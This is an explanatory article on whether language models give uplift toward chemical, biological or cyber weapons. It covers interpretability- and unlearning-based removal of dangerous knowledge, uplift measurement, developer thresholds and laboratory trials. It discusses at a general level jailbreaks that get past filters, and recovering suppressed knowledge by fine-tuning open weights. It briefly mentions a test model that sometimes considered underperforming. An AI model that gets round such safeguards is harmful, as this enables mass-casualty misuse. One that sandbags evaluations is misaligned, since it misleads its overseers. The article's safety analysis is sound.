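# Chemical, biological and cyberattack uplift from language models, and the proposal to remove dangerous knowledge by interpretability

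## The argument for removing dangerous knowledge from inside the model

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large body of writing, including a great deal of biology, chemistry and computer code. A model that can help a student with these subjects may therefore also be able to help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Developers and governments worry most about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They are concerned about uplift, which is how much more likely or able a person is to do a harmful task with a model than with the means they already have, such as a search engine.

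Companies mostly deal with this risk by training models to refuse dangerous requests and by adding filters, but people keep getting around both. Some researchers therefore propose finding where a model stores dangerous knowledge and suppressing or deleting it there. A user who got past such a model's refusals and filters would then get little dangerous information from it.

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues that mass killing takes both motive and ability, and that few people have both. Someone able to release a plague probably has years of training, a career and a lot to lose. A model that could lead an untrained person through the work would give that ability to people with the motive. Biology worries him most, because an attack could kill millions and defences are slow to organise. He ranks cyberattacks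 lower because they are less likely to kill and defenders have some hope of keeping up. He acknowledges that people with the motive may not want a weapon that takes months of patient work and could well infect them, but he considers this weak protection. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei writes that the cyber risks have arrived and that biological ones "may soon follow".

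### How a model holds knowledge

A model consists largely of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns input text into output text. To set the weights, a training program shows the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next piece, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the right prediction more likely. It repeats this an enormous number of times.

*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes training from learning. Training searches for weights that minimise error on a finite set of examples. Learning is the reduction of error on the wider range of cases from which those examples came. A model that has learned a subject can answer questions that appear in none of the documents it was trained on, and its answers usually depend on many of those documents. Nobody enters facts into particular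 weights or can look them up there.

Once training ends, a model's weights stay fixed. Each time the model processes a text, it also computes temporary numbers, called activations, that depend on that text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) observe in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that activations carry rich information about what the model is computing, but that to a human reader they are only lists of raw numbers. The model's knowledge is stored in its weights, but its use of that knowledge is easiest to see in the activations. A developer who wants to suppress dangerous knowledge can intervene on either, and the choice matters a good deal.

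### Refusals, filters and jailbreaks

After the first long round of training, developers train the model further to behave as a helpful assistant. This later training includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, call refusal training the primary safeguard against malicious use. It changes how the model responds but seems to leave most of the underlying knowledge in place. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites earlier measurements in which the locations where models store facts stayed largely the same through this later training, while the internal patterns linked to refusal changed substantially.

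A filter, or classifier, is a separate system that checks a request or an answer and can block or reroute it. Since mid-2025 Anthropic has run one that screens for answers related to biological weapons. According to Amodei, such filters account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of the company's models. He describes them as a second line of defence, needed because "all models can be jailbroken".

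A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help that its training or filters were meant to block. It may be a disguised request, an invented scenario or something that looks like nonsense to a person. The second 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, noted that defences were improving but that sophisticated attackers still got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts.

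All of this assumes that the developer runs the model and that users reach it over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. Its users can leave out the filter and undo refusal training by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of data. The same *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones, so a danger that first appears in a company's filtered model may soon appear in an open-weight one. Misuse of open-weight models is also harder to trace, according to a summary of the report's 2026 edition by the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD).

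### Amodei's case for looking inside

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its weights and activations. Its best-known public advocate is probably Amodei, who argued for it in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He starts from the fact that developers do not understand their own products the way engineers understand ordinary software. He writes, borrowing a phrase from his co-founder Chris Olah, that AI systems are "grown more than they are built", because developers set the conditions of growth but the resulting structure is hard to predict or explain. He attributes many worries about AI to this opacity, including deceptive models and the difficulty of using AI where the law requires decisions to be explained.

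Amodei's essay discusses weapons in one short paragraph, where he writes that the fear of misuse rests on how hard it is to keep a model from knowing dangerous information or from divulging what it knows. Filters try to prevent the divulging, but there are a huge number of ways to trick a model, and a developer learns that a trick works only when somebody tries it. Someone else might therefore succeed even if the developer's testers failed. Amodei suggests that if developers could look inside a model, they might find a way to "systematically block all jailbreaks" without waiting for each one to turn up. They might also learn which dangerous things the model knows.

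He does not explain how the blocking would work. He seems to mean that however a dangerous request is phrased, the model must represent the same dangerous subject internally before it can answer. A developer who could detect that subject in the activations would not need to foresee every phrasing. This would be a filter on the model's activations instead of its text, and the developer would not have to delete anything from the model.

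The essay cites real progress, but it is some distance from this goal. Anthropic's researchers had found more than 30 million features, patterns in a model's activations that correspond to concepts people can recognise, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would make 30 million about 3% of the total at most. The researchers could also strengthen or weaken individual features. When they amplified the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. In another exercise, one team planted a flaw in a model and several other teams found it, some with help from interpretability tools. None of these results concerned weapons, and confirming that a model can no longer help with a pathogen, however the user asks, is much harder than confirming that it keeps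 mentioning a bridge.

Amodei acknowledged that interpretability could not yet reliably diagnose problems in advanced models. He said he would bet strongly on it reaching that point within five to ten years, and that Anthropic aimed to detect most model problems by 2027. Anthropic also had a stake in the outcome, since it hoped to turn interpretability into a commercial advantage.

Two of the leading teams have since narrowed their aims. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) reported that their group at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure its progress directly. Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). The team had long aimed to fully understand how models work, but now puts more of its effort into research that could help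 safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including tools that monitor activations. Cammarata (2026) remains hopeful, arguing in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most individual units in modern models are readable as they stand.

### From reading to removing

Amodei calls only for reading what a model knows, not for erasing it. He compares this to an MRI scan, where a doctor scans the patient, treats the disease by other means, and scans again to check progress. In a footnote he advises developers to be very hesitant about training a production model directly on interpretability results, because interpretability would then stop being an independent check. He is concerned there with models that merely appear well behaved, but the same problem applies to dangerous knowledge. If a developer trained a model until a detector stopped finding knowledge of some hazardous subject, the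 knowledge might be gone or might have taken a form the detector misses, and the detector could no longer show which.

The proposal to erase dangerous knowledge comes from a separate line of research called unlearning, which tries to change a trained model so that it no longer shows some knowledge while keeping the rest. Researchers first developed unlearning for privacy, because European data protection law gives people a right to have their data deleted, and they wanted a way to honour that right after a model had trained on the data. In 2024, Li and colleagues applied the idea to weapons. They built the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a test of knowledge close to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and proposed that companies remove such knowledge before offering a model to the public. Their main argument was that even after a successful jailbreak, the model would lack the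 knowledge that a malicious user needs. They presented removal as one of several measures, which also included screening orders for synthetic DNA.

The idea reached governments in the same year, when the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) listed unlearning as a possible way to remove capabilities that could aid attacks with explosives, biological and chemical weapons, or malicious code. Ideally, the report said, the model should be unable to show the unwanted behaviour even when someone tries to extract the knowledge, in unfamiliar situations such as a foreign language, and after a small amount of fine-tuning. The report added that existing methods often fell short and could damage knowledge worth keeping.

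Triantafillou and colleagues define what it would mean to remove data or a concept from a model completely. Let *D* be all the data a model trained on, and let *A*(*D*) be the weights that the training procedure *A* produces from it. A developer who must delete one person's records, a set *S*, wants a model equivalent to *A*(*D* without *S*), the one that training would have produced without those records. They call this "untraining". For a whole concept or behaviour, the goal is a model equivalent to *A*(*D* without *S*-full), where *S*-full contains every example in the data that expresses that concept or behaviour. They reserve the word "unlearning" for this harder task.

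A toy case in the paper shows why reversing the effect of specific training data may not remove the knowledge it contains. A developer trains a model on a collection of shapes, then reverses the effect of two particular circles. The model still recognises circles because the data contains many others. Likewise, reversing the effect of a few alarming documents does little to remove dangerous knowledge if the same information is scattered through hundreds of ordinary ones.

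The definition creates two problems for removing weapons knowledge. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that the developer may be unable to list everything that belongs in *S*-full. A model can also sometimes answer correctly about material it never saw, by generalising from what it did see. A strong enough model might rebuild part of a dangerous subject from harmless science, so an unlearning method that fully met the definition would still leave some of the danger in place.

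Many interventions aim only to suppress dangerous knowledge, which stops the model from showing it but leaves it in the weights, where it could be recovered if it had not been removed. For example, a developer can weaken a concept in the activations while the model runs, which researchers call steering. The position paper *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (2026) points out that methods applied at this stage do not change the weights, so they act as filters and remove nothing. Such a method may work for a company that runs its own model, but it gives no protection once the weights are public, because whoever runs the model can skip the step.

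### The six premises

The case for removing dangerous knowledge by interpretability depends on six claims:

1. Frontier models give people serious uplift toward chemical or biological weapons or cyberattacks.
2. Much of that uplift comes from knowledge that the model holds.
3. Developers cannot rely on filters to withhold that knowledge.
4. Researchers can locate the knowledge inside the model and tell it apart from harmless knowledge.
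5. They can suppress it with little other damage.
6. The suppression lasts, including against people who try to undo it.

The case for removing dangerous knowledge applies only where models provide serious uplift, which may vary by domain and from year to year. For example, models could provide serious uplift for cyberattacks while it remains doubtful that they do for chemical weapons, or one year's models could provide no serious uplift while the next year's do.

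Uplift depends partly on a model's skill, and the larger that part is, the less there is to gain from deleting facts. Amodei writes that his concern about biology is "not merely fixed or static knowledge" but something closer to technical support, in which a model helps a person of average ability through weeks of mistakes and corrections. Li and colleagues similarly note that a model with a high WMDP score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps a weapon requires. A bigger problem for their proposal is that a model that reasons well but lacks certain facts could read them on the internet, or a user could paste them in.

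The argument depends least on its claim about filters. If filters worked well, removal would be less urgent for closed models, but a developer might still want it in case a filter failed. For open-weight models the claim is true almost by definition, since a person who runs the model at home doesn't have to use a filter.

Locating dangerous knowledge inside a model requires finding where the knowledge sits and distinguishing it from harmless knowledge. Only the interpretability version of the proposal depends on the first step. If that step fails, developers can still leave dangerous texts out of the training data, or train a model out of a subject by working on its answers alone. But every method must distinguish dangerous knowledge from harmless knowledge. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) singles out the assumption that developers can successfully target whole dual-use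 topics, such as synthetic biology, for removal. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and Prabhu, 2025) likewise gives dual-use knowledge as a main reason why unlearning cannot be a complete answer to AI safety.

Some damage to useful knowledge may be tolerable. Li and colleagues concede that removing knowledge of computer security may hurt defenders as much as attackers, and they suggest offering an unlearned model to everyday users and an unrestricted one to approved people such as security professionals and virologists. This eases the problem for closed models, but somebody must decide who qualifies, and the full model still exists and must be guarded.

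How durable the suppression must be depends on who is trying to undo it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, matches degrees of forgetting to kinds of attacker. If a model has only stopped producing the unwanted answers, the defence holds against people who can only send it text, and only under standard conditions, because adversarial prompts may bring the knowledge back. True forgetting would hold even against someone with the weights, but the survey describes it as an open challenge. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (November 2026), Shone and Dunlap found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. Hiding it may be enough for a closed model, provided the knowledge is harder to reach than it was behind a filter.

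Even true forgetting offers limited protection in an open-weight model. *DETER* (2026), a paper on making models resistant to retraining, starts from the fact that anyone who holds the weights can fine-tune the model on texts about the subject its developer removed. They don't need any of the old knowledge to have survived, only the texts, computing power and some skill in training models. Removal therefore protects an open-weight model only by adding the extra work of teaching it the subject again.

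## What uplift means and how it is measured

Uplift is the amount by which a frontier model raises a particular person's chance of succeeding at a particular harmful task. It equals *p*₁ − *p*₀, where *p*₁ is the person's chance of success with the model and *p*₀ is their chance with everything else they could use.

The result depends heavily on what counts as "everything else". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, measures uplift against the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a baseline "without generative AI". Fixed baselines like these help because, if developers compared each new model only with the last one, many small steps could add up to a large uplift that no single comparison would reveal.

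Organizations also use the word "uplift" differently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK AI Safety Institute defines it in terms of harmful tasks carried out by bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another, a comparison that involves no human.

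Uplift differs from capability, which is what a model can do regardless of who is using it. A model may write an excellent answer that its user cannot follow. Uplift also differs from access to information. A model that repeats a web page anyone could find gives little uplift, while one that spots a user's mistake may give uplift without supplying any new fact. Risk is broader, because it also depends on how many people try, how much harm they could do and what obstacles they face. A model that gives great uplift may pose little risk if only vetted people can use it. Google also considers which other models are publicly available. If a rival's public model is just as capable and has weaker safeguards, releasing another probably adds little risk.

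### Some hard cases

A model can save someone a month of searching for an answer that is already in a textbook. This barely changes a patient person's chance of success, but it helps someone who would have given up in the third week a lot. OpenAI allows for this by requiring that a harm be "net new", meaning that the same kind of person could not have caused it at the same scale or cost with older tools. A study can capture the saving by setting a deadline or measuring time directly.

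A model may also help experts and do little for novices, who may not know what to ask. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a similar pattern in chemistry, where the model helped more knowledgeable users more, although less expert users also benefited. A model therefore has no single level of uplift, and any figure must be reported with who received the help. Uplift to novices mainly increases the number of people attempting known weapons, while uplift to experts could lead to a new weapon.

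Confident wrong advice can push *p*₁ below *p*₀. *Principles and Guidelines* notes that a "treatment effect", the usual term in trials, can be negative, whereas "uplift" implies improvement. Chemists who tested Mythos 5 for Anthropic found that it stated quantities with equal confidence whether it had looked them up, estimated them or invented them. The chemists could tell the difference only by recalculating the quantities. An expert can do that, but a novice may spend weeks working from a wrong number. Such errors offer some protection, but it is unreliable because the next model may make fewer of them.

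### From question tests to laboratory trials

Nobody can ethically run the most direct experiment, which would be to give people a model and see whether they build a weapon. Researchers therefore use substitutes, and the more realistic ones cost more.

The cheapest measurement is a question test such as WMDP, which developers can repeat on every new model. Another, VCT, has multiple-choice questions about virology that include images. Experts average about 22% on it, and Anthropic considers a model notable if it matches them. A low score on such tests is fairly reassuring, since a model that cannot answer the questions is unlikely to be a good tutor, but a high score is less informative because the tests include no user and no practical work.

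Long graded tasks come closer to a real project. The model works through a problem with many steps, and a grader marks the answer against a list of things it should contain. On one such virology task, Mythos 5 scored slightly below an earlier model, partly because its answers were shorter and skipped small steps that earned marks. Anthropic did not think the model's relevant ability had fallen. Some tasks also have human scores. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics has given one RNA sequence design problem to 57 skilled people since 2018, and Anthropic gave the same problem to its models. Because the people and the models worked separately, the comparison measures capability, not uplift.

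In expert red-teaming, specialists play the attacker, asking the model for help at each stage of making a weapon and scoring its contribution on a fixed scale. Anthropic asks them to focus on whether the model could replace scarce expertise. This method is good at finding the stages where a model helps and the errors it repeats. However, the experts have to imagine how the work would have gone without the model, and they may unknowingly fill gaps with their own judgement.

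In a planning trial, participants write a plan and independent experts grade it. In Anthropic's chemical trial, seven chemists with doctorates had access to the model and three had only the internet. The control group makes it possible to compare plans written with and without the model, but a plan that experts grade highly may still fail in practice. Anthropic acknowledges that it could not check whether the model's biological designs would work.

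Researchers can avoid some of the danger by setting a harmless task that needs similar skills. Anthropic had six two-person teams spend 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from disease. Each team paired a biologist with an expert in using language models. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams beat every specialist team, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every team had the model, so the exercise did not test whether the specialists would have won without it. And if all six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five.

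A randomized trial in a laboratory is the most realistic and expensive method. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a model, and both groups attempt harmless lab procedures. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a large enough difference in success is probably due to the model. The trial also tests tacit knowledge, which is practical skill that people gain by doing and that is hard to convey in text. Bad advice from the model ruins experiments and so lowers the measured uplift.

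Such trials have their own weaknesses. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting these evaluations, warns that control participants may see AI text in ordinary search results, use a chatbot after hours or pick up tips from the other group. All of these would tend to make uplift look smaller than it is. Rewards for success can also affect participants' performance, and a paid volunteer may not persist as a determined attacker would. By the time the results appear, developers may have released a stronger model.

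For many of these tests, developers use a helpful-only model, a version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. An ordinary model may score badly because it lacks the knowledge or because it refused. The developer needs to know which, since an attacker with a working jailbreak would be limited only by what the model doesn't know. Testers can measure separately how well the safeguards hold. The helpful-only model is an imperfect substitute. Anthropic used an earlier version of Mythos 5 for some tests without comparing it directly with the final one, and even the helpful-only version sometimes considered refusing or underperforming. Anthropic judged that this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

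### The thresholds in force

Developers use these measurements to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. The table gives Anthropic's thresholds in the wording of its June 2026 system card, alongside those of OpenAI and Google. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Threshold | What the model can do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | "Significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage |
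| Anthropic, CB-2 | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" whose shortage is now the main obstacle to developing novel chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create known threats |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with equipment attached, complete the whole making of a regulated or new biological threat without human help |
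| OpenAI, cyber, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
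| Google, CBRN tracked level | Give people with low to medium resources uplift that creates a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm |
| Google, CBRN uplift level 1 | Give the same people uplift that results in additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| Google, cyber uplift level 1 | Give enough uplift with high-impact cyberattacks to result in additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

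These definitions measure different things. Google's thresholds are closer to measures of risk because they include expected harm. OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry defines uplift most clearly, because it specifies both the person being helped and the baseline. Its cyber thresholds mostly describe what the model can do by itself. Such abilities are easier to test for cyberattacks than for laboratory work, because a model can attack a practice network without a human participant but cannot do laboratory work without equipment or hands. OpenAI puts biological and chemical risks in one category, prioritizes biological tests and uses them as the indicator for both, so a model's help with chemical weapons may get less scrutiny.

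Anthropic covers its cyber tests in a separate chapter of its card from CB-1 and CB-2. It illustrates CB-2 with a well-resourced team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few world-leading specialists.

None of the biological thresholds includes a number. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that High could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Anthropic's "significantly" is similarly vague. The company admits that it is hard to say with full confidence whether a model passes CB-1, so it treats Mythos 5 as though it does. The critique also argues that models might help human hackers enormously before they automate anything, so a dangerous model could remain below OpenAI's High threshold for cyber.

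Under OpenAI's framework, a model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach Critical for cyber, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Shortly before, OpenAI had said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to reflect what future models can do.

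### Reading a result

Suppose that 100 people attempt a task with the internet alone and 100 others attempt it with the internet and a model. Five succeed in the control group and 17 in the model group. This hypothetical result could be reported in several ways.

| Measure | Calculation | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | 17% − 5% = 12 percentage points | "AI helps 12 more people in every 100" |
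| Risk ratio | 17% ÷ 5% = 3.4 | "AI more than triples success" |
| Odds ratio | (17 ÷ 83) ÷ (5 ÷ 95) ≈ 3.9 | "AI raises the odds nearly fourfold" |

A sceptical editor could also write "83% fail even with AI". All four headlines are accurate. The odds of success are the number of successes divided by the number of failures, so the odds ratio is larger than the risk ratio here. Readers often misread the odds ratio as "nearly four times as likely".

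The risk ratio and the odds ratio differ more when success is common. If success rose from 0.05% to 0.17%, both ratios would be about 3.4, but only 12 more people in every 10,000 would succeed. If it rose from 25% to 85%, the risk ratio would still be 3.4, while the odds ratio would be 17. The difference between the two success rates is usually the most useful figure for estimating danger, because multiplying it by the number of attempts gives the expected number of extra successes. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish the scores of people alone, the model alone and the two together, along with the ratio and its confidence interval.

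A confidence interval is a range of values reasonably compatible with the data. For a risk ratio with *a* successes among *n* people using the model and *c* among *m* people without it, a standard 95% interval is

ln(risk ratio) ± 1.96 × √(1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*c* − 1/*m*),

converted back from logarithms at the end. In the invented trial this runs from about 1.3 to 8.9, so the model might help slightly or multiply success almost ninefold. Most of the uncertainty comes from the term 1/*c*, because only five people in the control group succeeded. If three more of them had done so, the ratio would have dropped from 3.4 to 2.1. A trial ten times as large with the same success rates would narrow the interval to between 2.5 and 4.6.

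If three of 20 people succeed with the model and one of 20 succeeds without it, the risk ratio is 3, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.3 to 26. That result is compatible with the model cutting the success rate by two-thirds or multiplying it by 26. If nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is undefined. Real trials can be even smaller. A comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes laboratory studies with eight and ten participants.

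Researchers disagree about how strong the statistical evidence from uplift studies needs to be. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that these studies should describe in detail how people use the model rather than aim for statistical power, the ability to detect an effect that exists. Its reason is that regulators and designers do not yet need a yes-or-no answer. But developers do need one when they decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. *Principles and Guidelines* is much stricter, and accepts a new causal claim only if chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed less than 0.5% of the time. The invented trial with 200 people would pass the usual 5% standard but fail this one.

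A strict standard reduces false alarms, but it also makes real uplift easier to miss when few people succeed. A small trial that finds "no significant uplift" is therefore weak evidence of safety. One 2024 exercise in the *Threshold Exceedance* comparison got this result with only 15 teams, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

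## Evidence on chemical and biological weapons

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of uplift, which the research group Active Site ran in the summer of 2025. In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on harmless tasks modelled on the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site randomly gave about half of them language models as well as the internet. Those with models completed the main sequence of tasks no more often than those without.

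### The laboratory trial

Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions at an equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Staff gave them safety training and a list of goals, but participants had to work out the methods themselves and pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

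The 77 people in the model group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers, so filters do not explain the result. The 76 people in the control group worked behind firewalls that blocked all known AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Four of them later admitted using AI occasionally, but leaving them out changed none of the conclusions. The staff who judged the work did not know which group it came from.

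The trial had five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three made up the core sequence. Before the trial began, the team registered completion of all three as the main outcome.

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | Risk ratio 0.79, 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
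| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | Risk ratio 1.25, just short of significance |
| Assembling DNA | Lower | Higher | Not significant |
| Producing a virus | Higher | Lower | Not significant |
| Measuring RNA | Higher | Lower | Not significant |

The main result is based on only nine successes, and its interval ranges from models cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. Hong and colleagues planned the trial around much higher success rates, about 19% without models and 40% with them, and a survey of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At the rates that occurred, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. It shows that mid-2025 models did not enable a quarter of novices to complete the sequence, roughly the share forecasters had predicted, but it could easily have missed a moderate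 improvement.

The trial found the clearest sign of uplift in growing cells, where participants with models succeeded about six days sooner and needed fewer attempts. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with models and 40 of 64 without, a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. However, the trial compared five outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons. If the outcomes were independent, chance alone would produce a result this strong in at least one of them about 12% of the time.

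Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. The model group had a higher completion rate on every step except the last step of assembling DNA. Models therefore seem to have helped people start the tasks and get further in them. But leads on 21 steps are weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because people had to complete the earlier steps to reach the later ones, so a lead at the start of a task tends to persist.

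After seeing these results, the team fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that access to language models multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (Given the data and the statistical model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in this range.) They put the probability of any benefit at 85.5%. An analysis chosen after seeing the results deserves less weight than one registered in advance, but this is probably the best single estimate of how much the language models of that time helped novices in a laboratory.

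Participants with access to models sent them 23 prompts a day on average, but those who used them most were no more likely to succeed at growing cells. Four in ten people in this group never uploaded an image to a model. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

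The trial was easier than a real attempt to make a weapon in some ways, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory, obtain materials, or combine the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in other ways, because a determined person could take longer than eight weeks and study at home, which the rules forbade. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, partly because models have improved since.

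### The computer-based trial

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices models of about the same generation and found a large effect. The novices worked at a computer, answering difficult biology questions or completing design and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Their accuracy rose from about 5% without models to over 17% with them.

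Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. They label the interval as one for an odds ratio, while dividing one percentage by the other gives about 3.4. The effect is large on either measure.

On the virology test VCT, novices scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while expert virologists scored 22.2%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison may favor the novices. Models often scored higher alone than novices did using them, so people were evidently getting less help from the models than they could have. On a molecular biology test, for example, the best model scored 49.2% by itself, while novices using models scored 25.3%.

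The trial had its own weaknesses. Only ten people, all without science backgrounds, answered the question tests, alternating between working with and without models. That is a small sample even if each person answers many questions. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, did the longer tasks, usually one each. Some participants had experience in testing or prompting models, so although they were novices in biology, they may not have been novices in using AI. A few found test questions posted online, so the organisers ended one test early.

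### Why both results can be right

The two trials measured different things. A question test ends when someone submits an answer, but a novice in a laboratory then has to carry it out, notice what went wrong and describe the problem well enough for a model to help. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write test questions, using the right terms and including the relevant details. A beginner may not know which details matter.

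When a project has several stages, a real improvement at one of them can also be hard to detect in the share of people who finish. Suppose a project has three independent stages and 40% of people pass each one, so 6.4% finish. If a model raises the pass rate at one stage to 60%, 9.6% will finish. In a trial the size of Active Site's, this would mean about seven successes instead of five, too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

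Although models had a large effect in the computer-based trial overall, people with and without them effectively tied on one long virology task, scoring 53.4% and 58.2% respectively. The organisers had given every participant the key scientific paper for that task. Zhang and colleagues suspect that participants therefore had to read rather than search for information, which left the models with less to add. The result is shaky because the instructions to human participants accidentally left out a required section and models sometimes refused to help. If this explanation is correct, much of the uplift on such tasks comes from finding and explaining published information. That would support the claim that a model's knowledge matters, but it would also mean that a person with the right document could do without that knowledge.

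### Wrong advice or unskilled hands

The proposal to remove dangerous knowledge is based on the assumption that much of a model's uplift comes from its knowledge. If the novices in the laboratory failed because they lacked manual skill, better knowledge in the model would have helped them little, and removing it would do little to hinder an attacker. But more accurate models could provide much more uplift if the novices failed because the models gave them wrong advice.

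In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), of RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, went back to the participants' notebooks and conversations to answer that question. They followed the model group through the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose materials and a method before doing any work by hand.

| Stage reached | People | Lost since the previous stage |
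|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the model group | 77 | – |
| Requested materials | 60 | 17 |
| Used the right materials | 33 | 27 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 | 4 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 17 |

The original analysis credited 56 of the 60 with choosing correctly, because it counted anyone whose request included the right items, even if it also included several wrong ones. On that count, only 21% of those who chose correctly succeeded, which made the manual work look like the main obstacle. According to the notebooks, only 29 people used a workable combination in their last attempt, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded.

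Of the 48 people who requested materials and then failed, 31 had a plan that could not have succeeded. If all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41% had succeeded, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose a workable plan may also have been more careful workers. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that some of those with a bad plan might have failed in the lab anyway. The 17 who failed with a workable plan may have lacked manual skill, but they may also have received bad advice about the procedure.

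The limited uplift was at least partly due to the models' mistakes. Hong and colleagues had noticed that the models often proposed incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better. They expect a new trial could find greater uplift. The forecast is reasonable, but it is based on a reanalysis of one task in one group, and better answers may not lead to better laboratory work.

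Even if wrong advice was the main problem, the models did not necessarily lack a dangerous fact. The participants had the DNA sequences and needed to work out which ones fitted together. A model that does this well is reasoning about data the user supplied, so deleting stored facts about weapons might not prevent it. The same skill is also useful in much ordinary biology. The reanalysis therefore strengthens the case that future models could provide serious uplift more than the case that removing knowledge would prevent it.

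### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People who doubt that AI will help novices make weapons often point to tacit knowledge. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026, for SecureBio) responds that the term covers skills of very different difficulty. It can mean judgement that an expert could write down but usually does not, muscle memory, or practices shared by a team rather than held by one person.

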